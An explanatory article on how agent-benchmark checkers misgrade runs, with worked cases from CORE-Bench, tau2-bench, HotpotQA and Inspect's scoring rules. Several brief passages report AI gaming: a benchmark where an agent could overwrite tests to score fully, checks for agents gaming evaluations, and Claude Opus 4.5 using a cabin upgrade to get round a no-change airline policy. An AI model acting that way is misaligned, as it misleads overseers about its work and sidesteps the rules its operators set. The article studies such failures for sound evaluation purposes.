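# Grading errors in AI agent benchmarks and how to audit a checker against full transcripts

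## What produces a benchmark's pass rate?

An agent benchmark tests AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools to run commands, edit files, fill in web forms or query databases. The benchmark supplies the tasks and an environment in which to do them. After each attempt, or run, a program called the checker decides whether the agent succeeded and gives a verdict of pass or fail. The pass rate is the share of scored runs with a pass verdict. Companies quote pass rates when they release a model, and government testers rely on them too. The AI Security Institute, a British state body that tests AI models, most often reports its results as pass rates, according to its paper *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

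A checker can fail an agent that completed the task or pass one that didn't. You can't see either error in the pass rate, and following a single run to its end shows why.

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, a comparison of automatic checkers with human experts, illustrate the process with an errand. A user asks the agent to find a Google Pixel phone on a classifieds site and to make an offer in a comment. The software that runs the agent (the scaffold) turns the current web page into input for the model, either as a screenshot or as a text outline of the page's elements, known as an accessibility tree. The model produces some reasoning and an action, such as typing into the search bar. The scaffold passes the action to the browser, the page changes, and the loop starts again. If o stands for what is on the page, r for the reasoning and a for the action, the run is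 the sequence

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ₋₁, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ

The transcript is the full record of this sequence, together with the instruction and any files the agent made. The AI Security Institute collected 6,390 transcripts in one early exercise on hacking tasks, and many were as long as a novel.

An agent's final message may not match the state of the environment when it stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked. Success depends on whether the airline's database now contains a reservation.

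The grading harness is the software that then collects what the run produced, passes it to the checker and turns verdicts into a score. For the Pixel errand, the checker is a set of rules that somebody wrote for this one task. Lù and colleagues point out that such rules may fail an agent that finds a different but equally valid listing.

A pass rate summarizes the checker's verdicts over many runs. Agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators usually repeat each task. The AI Security Institute's 6,390 runs came from nine models on 71 tasks, or ten attempts per model and task. The most common summary is the average over attempts, but Anthropic describes two others, and the results can differ widely. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Its chance of succeeding all three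 times (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. Any errors the checker made on individual runs carry over into all of these figures. Runs for which the checker reached no verdict, perhaps because it crashed, are unscored and excluded from the pass rate as defined here, although some harnesses count them as failures.

People call both the scaffold and the grading harness "the harness", which causes confusion. Anthropic distinguishes an "agent harness", its other name for the scaffold, from an "evaluation harness", which hands out the tasks, records the runs, grades them and adds up the results. The terms are not settled elsewhere either. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft guide for comment. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, includes a request for terms that the field should standardize.

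A bad scaffold makes the agent actually fail. The AI Security Institute, for instance, instructed its agents to call a tool on every turn, but two of them did so less than half the time. If such an agent never finishes the task, the fail verdict is correct, even if the same model might have succeeded with another scaffold. A fault in the grading harness, by contrast, mislabels the agent's work without changing it.

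### Four families of checker

The simplest checker compares the agent's answer with a stored one. For example, Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, requires the agent to recover a secret string and submit it in the format given in the task description. The checker compares only that string and ignores how the agent obtained it. Some benchmarks require the whole answer to match, while others require only that the stored answer appear somewhere in the agent's text.

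State checks inspect what the agent changed and ignore what it wrote. In OSWorld, where agents operate a full desktop computer, scripts look at files, application settings, database contents and user interface elements after the run. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of common websites, checks the site's own records to confirm that an order exists, because a confirmation page is weak evidence. State checks provide richer evidence than the agent's text, but they cover only the parts of the environment that the script's author thought to inspect. If an OSWorld agent did the task but also deleted something unrelated, the script would still record a pass.

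Coding benchmarks can use test suites as checkers. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a reported bug from a public Python project and asks for a fix. The grading harness applies the fix and runs the project's tests. The fix passes only if the tests that failed before now succeed and the others still do. This checks the code's behavior only on the inputs in the tests.

The fourth family is the model judge, a language model that reads some description of the run and decides whether it passes. WebArena uses one for some of its tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) reports a case where this judge passed a wrong answer. The question was how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Logan airport, and the reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which makes 53.

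A judge's verdicts depend partly on what information its designers give it. Among the judges that Lù and colleagues tested, one received the agent's thoughts and actions plus the final screen, while another received a summary of how the page had changed at each step. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, recognized 86% of the successful runs when its input included the text outline of the final page, and 74% when it had neither the outline nor a screenshot.

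Anthropic's advice is to use fixed code where possible and a judge where necessary, because code is cheap and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form, while a judge is flexible but can vary between readings and needs comparison with human experts. Many benchmarks mix the families. WebArena has string matching, state checks and a judge, so its single pass rate is an average over checkers with quite different weaknesses. (A few benchmarks fit the scheme badly. MLE-bench, which sets machine-learning competitions, measures how good a result is by its place on a leaderboard.)

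### Four cells

Every scored run falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the agent did the task and whether the checker passed the run. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and does the task in only the first 50. Two checkers grade the same runs. Checker A passes runs 1 to 40, and checker B passes runs 21 to 60.

| | Verdict: pass | Verdict: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Run did the task | Correct pass (A: 40, B: 30) | False rejection (A: 10, B: 20) |
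| Run did not do the task, or used a forbidden shortcut | False acceptance (A: 0, B: 10) | Correct fail (A: 50, B: 40) |

Both checkers report a pass rate of 40%. Yet A is wrong about runs 41 to 50, and B is wrong about runs 1 to 20 and 51 to 60. They have no error in common, and B makes three times as many. The reason is simple arithmetic:

reported pass rate − true success rate = (false acceptances − false rejections) / scored runs

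Wrongly rejected successes and wrongly accepted failures offset each other in the pass rate. The pass rate can therefore be exactly right even if the checker rejected every success and accepted an equal number of failures. This is a problem for anyone comparing two agents, and a worse one for anyone who wants to use the passing runs, for example as training data.

Real checkers do behave like this. Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 runs by web agents from five benchmarks, and compared those labels with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own rules and of twelve model judges. They report precision (the share of pass verdicts that the experts agreed with) and recall (the share of successful runs that got a pass). The official rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. From each such pair one can work out what happens to every 100 runs that the experts called successful:

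| Checker | Correct passes | False rejections | False acceptances | All pass verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 56 | 44 | 11 | 67 |
| AER-C, an earlier judge design | 72 | 28 | 34 | 106 |
| GPT-4o judge with the final page's text outline | 83 | 17 | 36 | 119 |

The rules understate the agents' success by a third, and the GPT-4o judge overstates it by about a fifth. AER-C works from a written caption of the final screen, and about one in three of its pass verdicts is wrong. Yet its pass rate would be only 6% too high in relative terms, so someone who looked only at pass rates would take it for the best of the three checkers.

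These figures treat the experts' labels as correct. Human labels are a strong reference, but they are sometimes wrong. When a second annotator relabelled one agent's WebArena runs, the two agreed on success 89.3% of the time. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert later reviewed a sample of 30 better-quality runs that the original annotators had marked as successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one of the 8, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a mobile screenshot. The sample was small and came from one slice of the data.

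### Task validity and outcome validity

A pass rate can mislead either because the checker gives wrong verdicts or because the task does not test what it should, however well the checker works. Zhu and colleagues separate these two problems in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they based on 17 benchmarks used by leading AI companies and on faults that others had documented. The checklist has 43 items, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a plain-language summary of the work.

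A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. It has outcome validity if a pass from the checker means that the agent succeeded at the task. Together, these mean that an agent should pass exactly when it has the capability.

Each equivalence can fail in either direction. Outcome validity fails through false acceptance or false rejection. Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an agent without the capability pass, or when a broken task stops an agent that has it. Broken tasks are hard to place in the four cells, because the fail verdict can be correct and still be no evidence about the agent. In WebArena, for example, a website in the test environment has refused further requests because the agent had sent too many, which kept the agent from finishing.

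Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten fell short in how they reported their results. The researchers measured the effect on agents' scores for some of these benchmarks. Scores were 28 percentage points too low in the part of OSWorld that uses the Chrome browser, and about 31 points too high on KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors.

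Both counts of seven in ten include any benchmark that misses even one item in the item-by-item tables, so they don't measure how far off a typical score is. The items vary enormously in importance. MLE-bench is among the seven with task-validity flaws because its prompt does not state which versions of Python and PyTorch the agent should use. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, is in the same group because an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. Only Cybench satisfies every item on both kinds of validity in these tables.

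The two kinds of validity are also harder to separate than their definitions imply. Zhu and colleagues introduce broken task validity with tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark on which an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. But in their table, they give tau-bench full marks for task validity and list the fault under outcome validity. Either classification is defensible, because one can blame the task for being passable by inaction or the checker for accepting inaction.

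Benchmark builders have started using the checklist. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a scientific data visualization benchmark, organizes its validity study around the two criteria. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment-banking tasks, checks that an agent that does nothing scores zero, which holds because such an agent delivers no files. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate agent computes each score with a standard evaluator, so the tested agent's code never grades its own result, and another agent inspects every transcript for attempts to game the evaluation. All three sets of builders assessed their own benchmarks. Most of the checklist concerns design, such as whether somebody verified the tests, whether the answer is hard to guess, and whether the environment starts clean. A benchmark can satisfy these items and still have a checker that gives the wrong verdict on a particular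 run.

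## How does a checker mark a correct answer wrong?

In the comparison by Lù and colleagues, the benchmarks' own rules rejected 44% of the runs that the experts called successful. When a checker compares a correct answer with the stored answer and still marks it wrong, the stored answer may be wrong or the matching rule may be too narrow.

### Wrong reference values

tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, has a wrong answer key in its Task 7. A customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. It also makes all five tool calls that the task's author expected and leaves the database in the right state. The checker fails the run anyway, because it searches the final message for the string "1628". Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*,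 trace the number to a mistake in the key: $1,628 includes reservations that the customer had asked to cancel.

This run would still fail if the checker were more lenient about wording, because the stored number is wrong. The string search could also pass an agent that mentions the old total next to the new one, and it would fail an agent that wrote "$1,628" with a comma unless the harness strips punctuation first.

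Wrong answer keys are common in this family of benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs many agents on the same benchmarks, warns on its site that 24 of the 50 original tau-bench airline tasks have known faults in grading or task description. HAL's page for the cleaned set of 26 gives examples from the excluded tasks. Some keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's written policy forbids cancelling, so an agent could pass only by breaking that policy. The maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026 under the name tau3-bench, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

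Vaghasiya and colleagues found Task 7 in an audit of four benchmarks for tool-using agents, published in July 2026. They ran one agent on each benchmark and kept the complete transcripts. Three experts then judged whether the agent had done what the user wanted and settled their disagreements.

| Benchmark | How the checker decides | Tasks | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | Database comparison plus checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
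| BFCL v4, a test of function calling | Comparison of calls and of a simulated environment | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas, tasks across many tool servers | Model judge that looks for expected claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench, also with many tool servers | Model judge with criteria it generates itself | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| All four | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

For tau2-bench, Vaghasiya and colleagues count eight false rejections and three false acceptances. Nearly 10% of the verdicts were wrong, but the errors partly cancelled out, so the agent's pass rate was about 4.5 percentage points too low.

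I would not apply the 18.5% to other benchmarks, because it averages four very different checkers, each tested with a single agent. I would also treat the experts' labels with some caution. The review took 89 hours in all, or 10.8 minutes per task, so if all three experts read every transcript, each averaged less than four minutes per task. Vaghasiya and colleagues also call the tau2-bench tasks its retail set, although Task 7 is about flights. They propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which gives them an interest in finding fault with the others. Its checker disagreed with the experts on 19 of 420 runs, every time by being too strict. These concerns don't affect the finding on Task 7, because anyone can check it by redoing the sum.

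LiveMCPBench, which did worst, has no fixed reference. For each task, a language model writes a list of key points that a good run should cover, and a model judge grades the run against that list. The model writes a new list every time, so the same work can be graded against a stricter list one time than another. Human annotators wrote out steps for the tasks, but the harness uses them only when the model fails to produce a list.

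Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the whole benchmark 23 times with the same agent. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each of the 95 tasks independently had a 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. Because the agent started afresh each time, the spread includes both the agent's variation and the judge's. Separating them would require grading the same stored transcripts repeatedly.

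### Numeric tolerances that are too narrow

A checker can also reject a correct number when the answer key is right. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper. The agent must run the code and answer questions about the results, such as a model's test accuracy or the label of a line in a plot. The benchmark uses 90 papers, 45 of which are kept for testing.

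Some scientific programs use random numbers and give a slightly different result each time. To allow for this, the team ran each paper's code three times by hand and computed a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. The checker accepts any number inside it. For n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 4.30 for three runs. The margin is therefore about five standard deviations. If the three runs give accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, then s is 0.01 and the checker accepts anything from about 0.77 to 0.87.

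That is generous for answers that vary between runs, but only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions have such answers. When a numeric answer is the same in all three runs, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An agent that runs the same calculation with a different library version may get a result that differs in the twelfth decimal place, and the checker then marks it wrong. One such mismatch fails the whole task, because the agent must answer every question in a task correctly.

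Rounding causes a similar problem. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, describes a question about an accuracy value that appears unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure, both from a paper's output. The answer key contained the value from the figure, so an agent that read the text file failed.

The team needed two repairs. The first accepts numbers slightly outside the interval, using the default tolerance of a standard Python function, roughly one part in 100,000. This covers differences in computer arithmetic but not rounding, since 0.8213 and 0.82 differ by more than one part in 1,000. The second repair accepts an unrounded result when the answer key holds the rounded one.

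A result can still vary after three matching runs. In one case, several agents failed a question without making any visible mistake. The team ran the code twice more and the answer changed, although all three original runs had matched. Even an answer that comes up in only 80% of runs will come up three times in a row about half the time. In another case, the answer depended on whether the agent used Python 3.12 with recent libraries or the older version that the team had used.

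### The re-grading of CORE-Bench

When CORE-Bench came out in 2024, the best agent scored 21% on its hardest level, where the agent has to install the software and work out how to run the code. In late November 2025, HAL reported 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, the scaffold HAL used to compare models on this benchmark. Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and that some of the fail verdicts were wrong. On December 3, after three days of checking, Sayash Kapoor announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the new scaffold raised the score to 78% and that correcting the grading by hand raised it to 95%.

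The announcement combines two changes, and it is easy to credit the model or the grading with too much. The step from 42% to 78% owes nothing to corrected grading. The model and the checker were the same, and the agent passed 35 of 45 tasks instead of 19. The same change of scaffold had quite different effects on other models, all graded automatically:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
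| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

The correction accounts only for the rise from 78% to 95%. The team found errors in nine tasks. In eight of them, it read Opus 4.5's answers and judged them correct. The checker had rejected some because of the zero-width intervals, and others were valid readings of an ambiguous question. The team removed the ninth task because the code had to download a dataset from an address that no longer worked.

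HAL's own leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, confirms the final figure, listing this agent at 77.78% before manual validation and 95.5% after. These percentages correspond to 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44, which fits Kapoor's statement that the agent really failed only two. The count of eight corrected verdicts is harder to reconcile. If the removed task was among the ten original failures, only seven others can have become passes. Eight is possible if the agent originally passed the removed task, but that would be odd for a task that nobody can reproduce. The discrepancy is one task, or about two percentage points, and doesn't change the overall conclusion.

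A more serious limitation is that the other 48 rows of the leaderboard still show automatic grades, so you can compare them with the 78% score but not with the 95% score. Nobody knows how many correct answers the checker rejected in the runs that scored 42%.

The correction also changed grades only from fail to pass. Nadgir and colleagues later examined passes as well and found 20 tasks where an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper's result. They found 15 tasks with other errors, compared with nine in December. One had a wrong key (it gave the lowest value on an axis instead of the highest), three had faulty or unclear questions, seven had grading errors and four were unsolvable.

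Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with the CORE-Agent scaffold and 89.7% with the Claude Code scaffold on the revised benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, a difference of only three of the 39 tasks. The tasks, time limits and reasoning settings had changed, so this doesn't refute the earlier 36-point gap, but it does make that gap a poor estimate of what Claude Code adds in general. Scaffolds still mattered a great deal for other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with CORE-Agent and 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex CLI on the same corrected tasks.

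Nobody noticed the grading errors for more than a year because a checker can wrongly reject only correct work, and early agents produced little of it. They often got stuck installing the software. Suppose a checker fails 19% of correct runs, which is about the rate for Opus 4.5 if eight of its 42 successes were rejected at first. An agent that succeeds on 20% of tasks loses about four points, and the checker causes only about one in 20 of its recorded failures. An agent that succeeds on 95% loses about 18 points, and the checker causes nearly four in five of its recorded failures. A benchmark's grading can therefore seem fine for years and then become the main limit on scores. Kapoor recommends reading the last unsolved tasks by hand.

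### Checks that allow only one route

The CORE-Bench checker rejected some answers from agents that had solved the task by a correct method its designers hadn't expected. Checks on the state of an environment are also prone to rejecting correct work. BFCL v4 compares the agent's simulated environment with a reference state, and Vaghasiya and colleagues found that it sometimes compared a whole object when only a few fields mattered to the user, so a difference in punctuation could fail the run. The checker could also end a run after a wrong step, before the agent had a chance to correct it.

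In one set of 50 BFCL tasks, the checker failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the states didn't match. Some of those agents had truly left out a required action, so the 20 are not all false rejections. The label "state mismatch" covers both cases, and only the transcript tells them apart. (Unit tests for code can be too narrow in the same way, as in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro.)

It isn't always clear whether an unexpected solution should pass. In one tau2-bench scenario, which Anthropic discusses in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, a distressed customer asks an airline agent to change a basic economy flight. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights, so the expected answer is a refusal. But the policy also lets passengers upgrade their cabin and change flights in the higher classes. Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket, then changed the flight.

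*Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the checker recorded a fail "because Claude's way of helping the customer was unanticipated". Anthropic presents the episode as creative problem solving, which it has an obvious interest in doing. But the model's system card, which the commentary also quotes, calls the same behavior loophole exploitation.

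Whether this is a false rejection depends on whether the task was to follow the policy's wording or its purpose. The agent complied with the wording, and the checker enforced a rule the agent had never been given. But an airline would probably still have wanted the agent to refuse. Anthropic found that the behavior disappeared when the policy explicitly ruled out every path to a change. With that sentence in the task, it would clearly be correct to fail an agent for using the upgrade trick. Fixing the task's text is therefore better than changing the checker to accept the second route, because that change would settle a policy question the benchmark's designers had left open.

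### Exact strings and reversed rankings

A string match allows the least variation in an answer. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, which examines whether a better scaffold lets a model solve new tasks or only makes it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve. One of their benchmarks was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one text and whose usual checker requires an exact match on the whole answer.

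One test compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, two sizes of the same open model, on 300 questions with 128 attempts each. Exact match gave the larger model the lower average score, which was suspicious because it had rejected correct replies for containing extra words. Asked whether Loudspeakers or Marcy Playground formed first, the larger model replied "Marcy Playground was formed first." The stored answer was "Marcy Playground", so the reply counted as wrong. A reply that a player "is a right-back for Liverpool" also counted as wrong because the stored answer was "right-back".

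Kim and colleagues therefore used a more tolerant checker, which accepts an answer if it contains the stored string and a model judge confirms that it is correct. The string condition alone would pass a wrong answer such as "It was not Marcy Playground". With the new checker, the larger model scored higher.

Random variation is an unlikely explanation with 38,400 attempts per model. A difference in answer style alone could cause the reversal. In an invented example, a large model answers 70% of questions correctly but writes 20% of its correct answers as full sentences, while a small model answers 60% correctly and writes 5% of its correct answers that way. Exact match rejects the full sentences, so the large model scores 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% and the small one 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. If the checker wrongly rejected the same share of every model's correct answers, the gap between the models would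 shrink but not reverse. The size of the actual reversal is unknown because Kim and colleagues give the two orderings but not the scores behind them.

The answers themselves justify Kim and colleagues' change to the checker, because anyone can read them and see that they are right. This evidence matters because Kim and colleagues call the original ranking counterintuitive, and they may have changed the checker because they disliked it. A larger model isn't necessarily better, so a checker chosen because it puts the models in the expected order would prove nothing. However, the printed examples are few, were chosen to make the point, and all come from the larger model.

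The parallel correction on AppWorld is easier to defend because it involves no model judge. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps. Some tasks ask for information and others only for an action. The original checker failed agents that carried out the action perfectly but also submitted an unrequested answer. Kim and colleagues kept all the original passes and changed a fail to a pass only if every check on the apps' state succeeded, the record contained no execution error, and the unrequested answer was the only remaining fault. This narrow change moved the average score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from below that of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B to above it.

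### Is following the format part of the task?

The strict checkers can reasonably be defended, because other software often reads an agent's output, and a program that expects a name or a number may break when it gets a sentence. In that case, an agent that ignores a required format has failed at something its user needed. On this view, Qwen3-32B's lower score is deserved, and the tolerant checker fails to detect a real weakness.

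The argument works only if the agent knew about the requirement. CORE-Bench requires agents to enter their answers in a particular JSON file (JSON is a standard format for structured data), so an agent that writes them elsewhere has disregarded an instruction. In the rounding failures, however, nobody had told the agents how many decimals to give, and both versions of the number appeared in the paper's own output. For one question, the answer key contained the text "True", and an agent that entered the JSON value for true failed because the types differed, though the difference would probably not matter to any user.

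If the HotpotQA prompt demanded a bare name, the larger model broke a rule, and a fail is defensible. But the resulting ranking shows which model is better at giving bare names. People use HotpotQA to find out which model is better at combining facts from several texts, and the ranking is no longer good evidence of that.

Format errors are also unusually easy to fix from outside the model. Siegel and colleagues built a check into CORE-Agent to make sure it submitted its answers properly, with the right keys. Kim and colleagues point out that a scaffold can gain a lot on a benchmark by reformatting answers that were already correct. Someone choosing a finished product may want format errors to count, because customers will run into them. But counting them as inability underestimates what a model could do with a little more engineering. A benchmark can serve both purposes by recording completion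 and format separately.

A checker can also be too tolerant, as a case from Kim and colleagues' own tests shows. Banking77 asks for the single category that fits a customer's message. For the message "I need a new card and I live in the United States," the agent answered with two categories, "order_physical_card; country_support", of which the second was correct. The scaffold caused the error by picking a prompt that allowed several labels, which an earlier legal benchmark had needed. The fail verdict was still correct, because the task was to choose one category and the agent hadn't. The answer resembles a formatting slip, and a checker that only searched for the right string would have passed it.

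## What happens when a result is not text, or when the check itself breaks?

In CORE-Bench and HotpotQA, the checkers received correct answers but rejected them. In other runs, the agent's finished work never reaches the checker, or the checker crashes, runs out of time or relies on a judge whose reply the harness can't read. If the harness records these cases as fails, they look the same in the results as runs where the agent couldn't do the task.

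### How finished work gets lost

Suppose a task asks for a chart of a company's monthly sales. The agent writes a plotting script, runs it, looks at the picture and ends with the message "The chart is ready." The chart is correct. It is saved as an image file in the agent's working folder and also appears as a picture in a tool result, but the grading harness still has to pass it to the checker.

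1. The harness reads the agent's messages and tool results, which can contain images as well as text. Code written for text-only benchmarks may keep the text and drop the rest, leaving only "The chart is ready."
2. The harness copies files out of the agent's environment before shutting it down. If it looks only in a folder called "output" and the agent saved the chart elsewhere, it copies nothing.
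3. The harness converts the result into the type that the checker expects. A table, a number or a structured object may have to become a string, and a failed conversion can return an empty one.
4. The harness hands the result to the checker. A model judge that can't process images may receive only the file's name.

The checker then compares an empty string or a file name with the reference and records a failure. No error message appears, because no program crashed. An agent that completed the task would get a zero, the same score BankerToolBench gives an agent that does nothing.

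Few such losses are publicly documented. The type mismatch over "True" in CORE-Bench resembles a loss at the third step, although the answer did arrive. At the fourth step, the GPT-4o mini judge recognized fewer successes when Lù and colleagues gave it neither a screenshot nor a text outline. Several recent benchmarks have rules relevant to the problem, but none of those discussed below documents a harness that dropped a finished image or file. This lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the loss is rare, because it leaves so little trace. Even someone who reads the transcript may not notice the loss if the transcript lacks screenshots too.

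Work saved in the wrong place can be the agent's fault or the harness's. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which presents a curated collection of agent tasks, has a category for runs in which the agent produced the right content but wrote it to the wrong path, file name or range of spreadsheet cells. Its instructions for using the category start with identifying the required location. If the task specified that location, the agent didn't follow an instruction; otherwise, the harness checked a place the agent had no reason to use.

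The paper excludes this category from the failure types it counted over 6,028 runs, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens. It also gives no separate figure for a related category, output in the wrong format, because agreement between the model judge and the reference labels was too low. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was below 0.5.

Some files are missing because the agent never made them. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes a cafeteria meal-planning task that requires five files. The original agent saved all five before it reached its token limit. A revised version hit the same limit after 33 model calls, with four files saved and the calendar missing, and scored zero. The calendar would also have been missing from the saved folder if the agent had made it but the harness had failed to collect it. An auditor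 can distinguish the two cases by checking the transcript for a command that created the calendar.

How much a lost file costs depends on the scoring rule. In EvoCowork, one missing file cancels the credit for the other four. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares scaffolds on realistic workflows, gives partial credit. Each task i consists of modules j with weights w that add up to 1, and x is 1 if a module passes all its checks and 0 otherwise:

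Qᵢ = gᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

The factor g is 1 unless the agent did something prohibited, such as disclosing sensitive data. In that case g is 0, which makes the whole score 0. In a sales-data task where three modules pass and the report fails, the score is 0.79. It would be the same if the harness had lost a good report.

Harness-Bench's checkers examine only the files the agent produced and the final state of the workspace or application. They can give credit for a chart saved to disk, but they would give none for a correct answer that appears only in the agent's final message. A safer design also gives the checker the agent's messages. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026), which improves an agent and its model judge together, gives the judge both the record of the run and the files it produced.

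Images can also get lost on the way to the agent. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a simulated user sends pictures to an agent, and a judge checks whether the simulated user did its part. The judge is instructed to look for image identifiers attached to the message and ignore the wording. The simulated user can promise a photo without attaching one, and if the agent then fails, it is because the task was broken.

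Benchmark designers can avoid the collection problem by asking for text answers. Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues did this in HyperBrowseComp, a set of 423 difficult web searches in 13 languages. About 64% of the questions require evidence from videos, scanned books, maps or other non-text sources, but every answer is a short name, date or number. But such a benchmark can't test whether an agent can produce a good chart or spreadsheet.

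### Why dropping the affected tasks doesn't help

Leaving out image tasks because a harness can't handle images can misrepresent an agent's performance. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, 10 of which require an image. Agent A does all 10 correctly, but the harness loses every image. A also passes 24 of the other 40 tasks, and the verdicts on those 40 are all correct. Without the image tasks, A scores 60% (24 of 40), although it did 68% of the full benchmark correctly (34 of 50).

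The harness reports 24/50, or 48%. Without the ten image tasks, the score is 24/40, or 60%. The true success rate is 34/50, or 68%. Dropping the image tasks removes the false failures but also the ten tasks on which this agent did best.

Now add agent B, which can't make images at all and passes 26 of the other 40 tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate as reported | 48% | 52% |
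| Pass rate without the image tasks | 60% | 65% |
| True success rate | 68% | 52% |

B leads in both pass rates, even though A did eight more tasks. B's reported score happens to be right, but dropping the image tasks makes it wrong by 13 points.

If w is the share of tasks that need an image, p the success rate on the other tasks and q the success rate on the image tasks, then

reported rate = (1 − w) · p

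rate after dropping = p

true rate = (1 − w) · p + w · q

The second equals the third only if q = p, that is, if the agent is exactly as good at the lost tasks as at the rest. When 20% of the tasks are lost, the error from dropping them is a fifth of the difference between p and q, and it can go in either direction. A's verdicts alone show only that its true rate lies between 48% (if no image was right) and 68% (if all were). To narrow that range, somebody has to find the ten images and grade them. If the harness deleted them with the agent's environment, the only option is to run the tasks again, but the new attempts are little evidence about the old ones.

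### Verdicts, errors and unscored runs in Inspect

The same arithmetic applies when the agent submits its work but the checker produces no verdict. Evaluators must then decide whether the run counts. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has explicit rules for this. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a checker can end in three ways.

A checker can return a verdict, which counts toward the score. It can also fail with an error, for instance from a bug in its code, a broken environment or an unusable reference answer, in which case Inspect stores the error and gives the run no score. Finally, it can finish normally without reaching a verdict, typically because a model judge's reply contained no grade that the program could extract. Inspect marks such a run as unscored with a "not a number" value and leaves it out of the average.

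The policy's worked example has one run of each kind, plus a second verdict:

| Run | What happened | Value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | The checker crashed | None | No |
| 4 | The judge's reply was unreadable | None | No |

One of the four runs was correct, but only two received a verdict, so the accuracy is 1/2. Suppose run 3 had crashed earlier, while the agent was still working, and the evaluators had switched on an option to grade whatever the agent had done by then. If the checker marks that unfinished work as incorrect, run 3 counts toward the total and the accuracy falls to 1/3. A harness that counts every missing verdict as a failure would report 1/4.

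Inspect treats unreadable output differently depending on whether the tested model or a judge wrote it. If the model ignored a format it was asked to use, the standard text checkers mark its answer incorrect. This fits the earlier conclusion that a strict format is fair if the agent knew about it. If a judge's reply is unreadable, the built-in judges leave the run unscored. UK AISI reasons that the judge is part of the measuring instrument, so its malfunction is not evidence about the model.

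The rule works less well for a lost image. Under the policy, an empty reply counts as the model's own failure, so it scores zero and stays in the denominator. If an agent saved its chart but ended without a closing message, a checker that read only text could classify the run as an empty reply. The policy has no separate rule for images and files, so whoever writes the checker must make it test whether the expected file arrived and raise an error if the harness failed to collect it.

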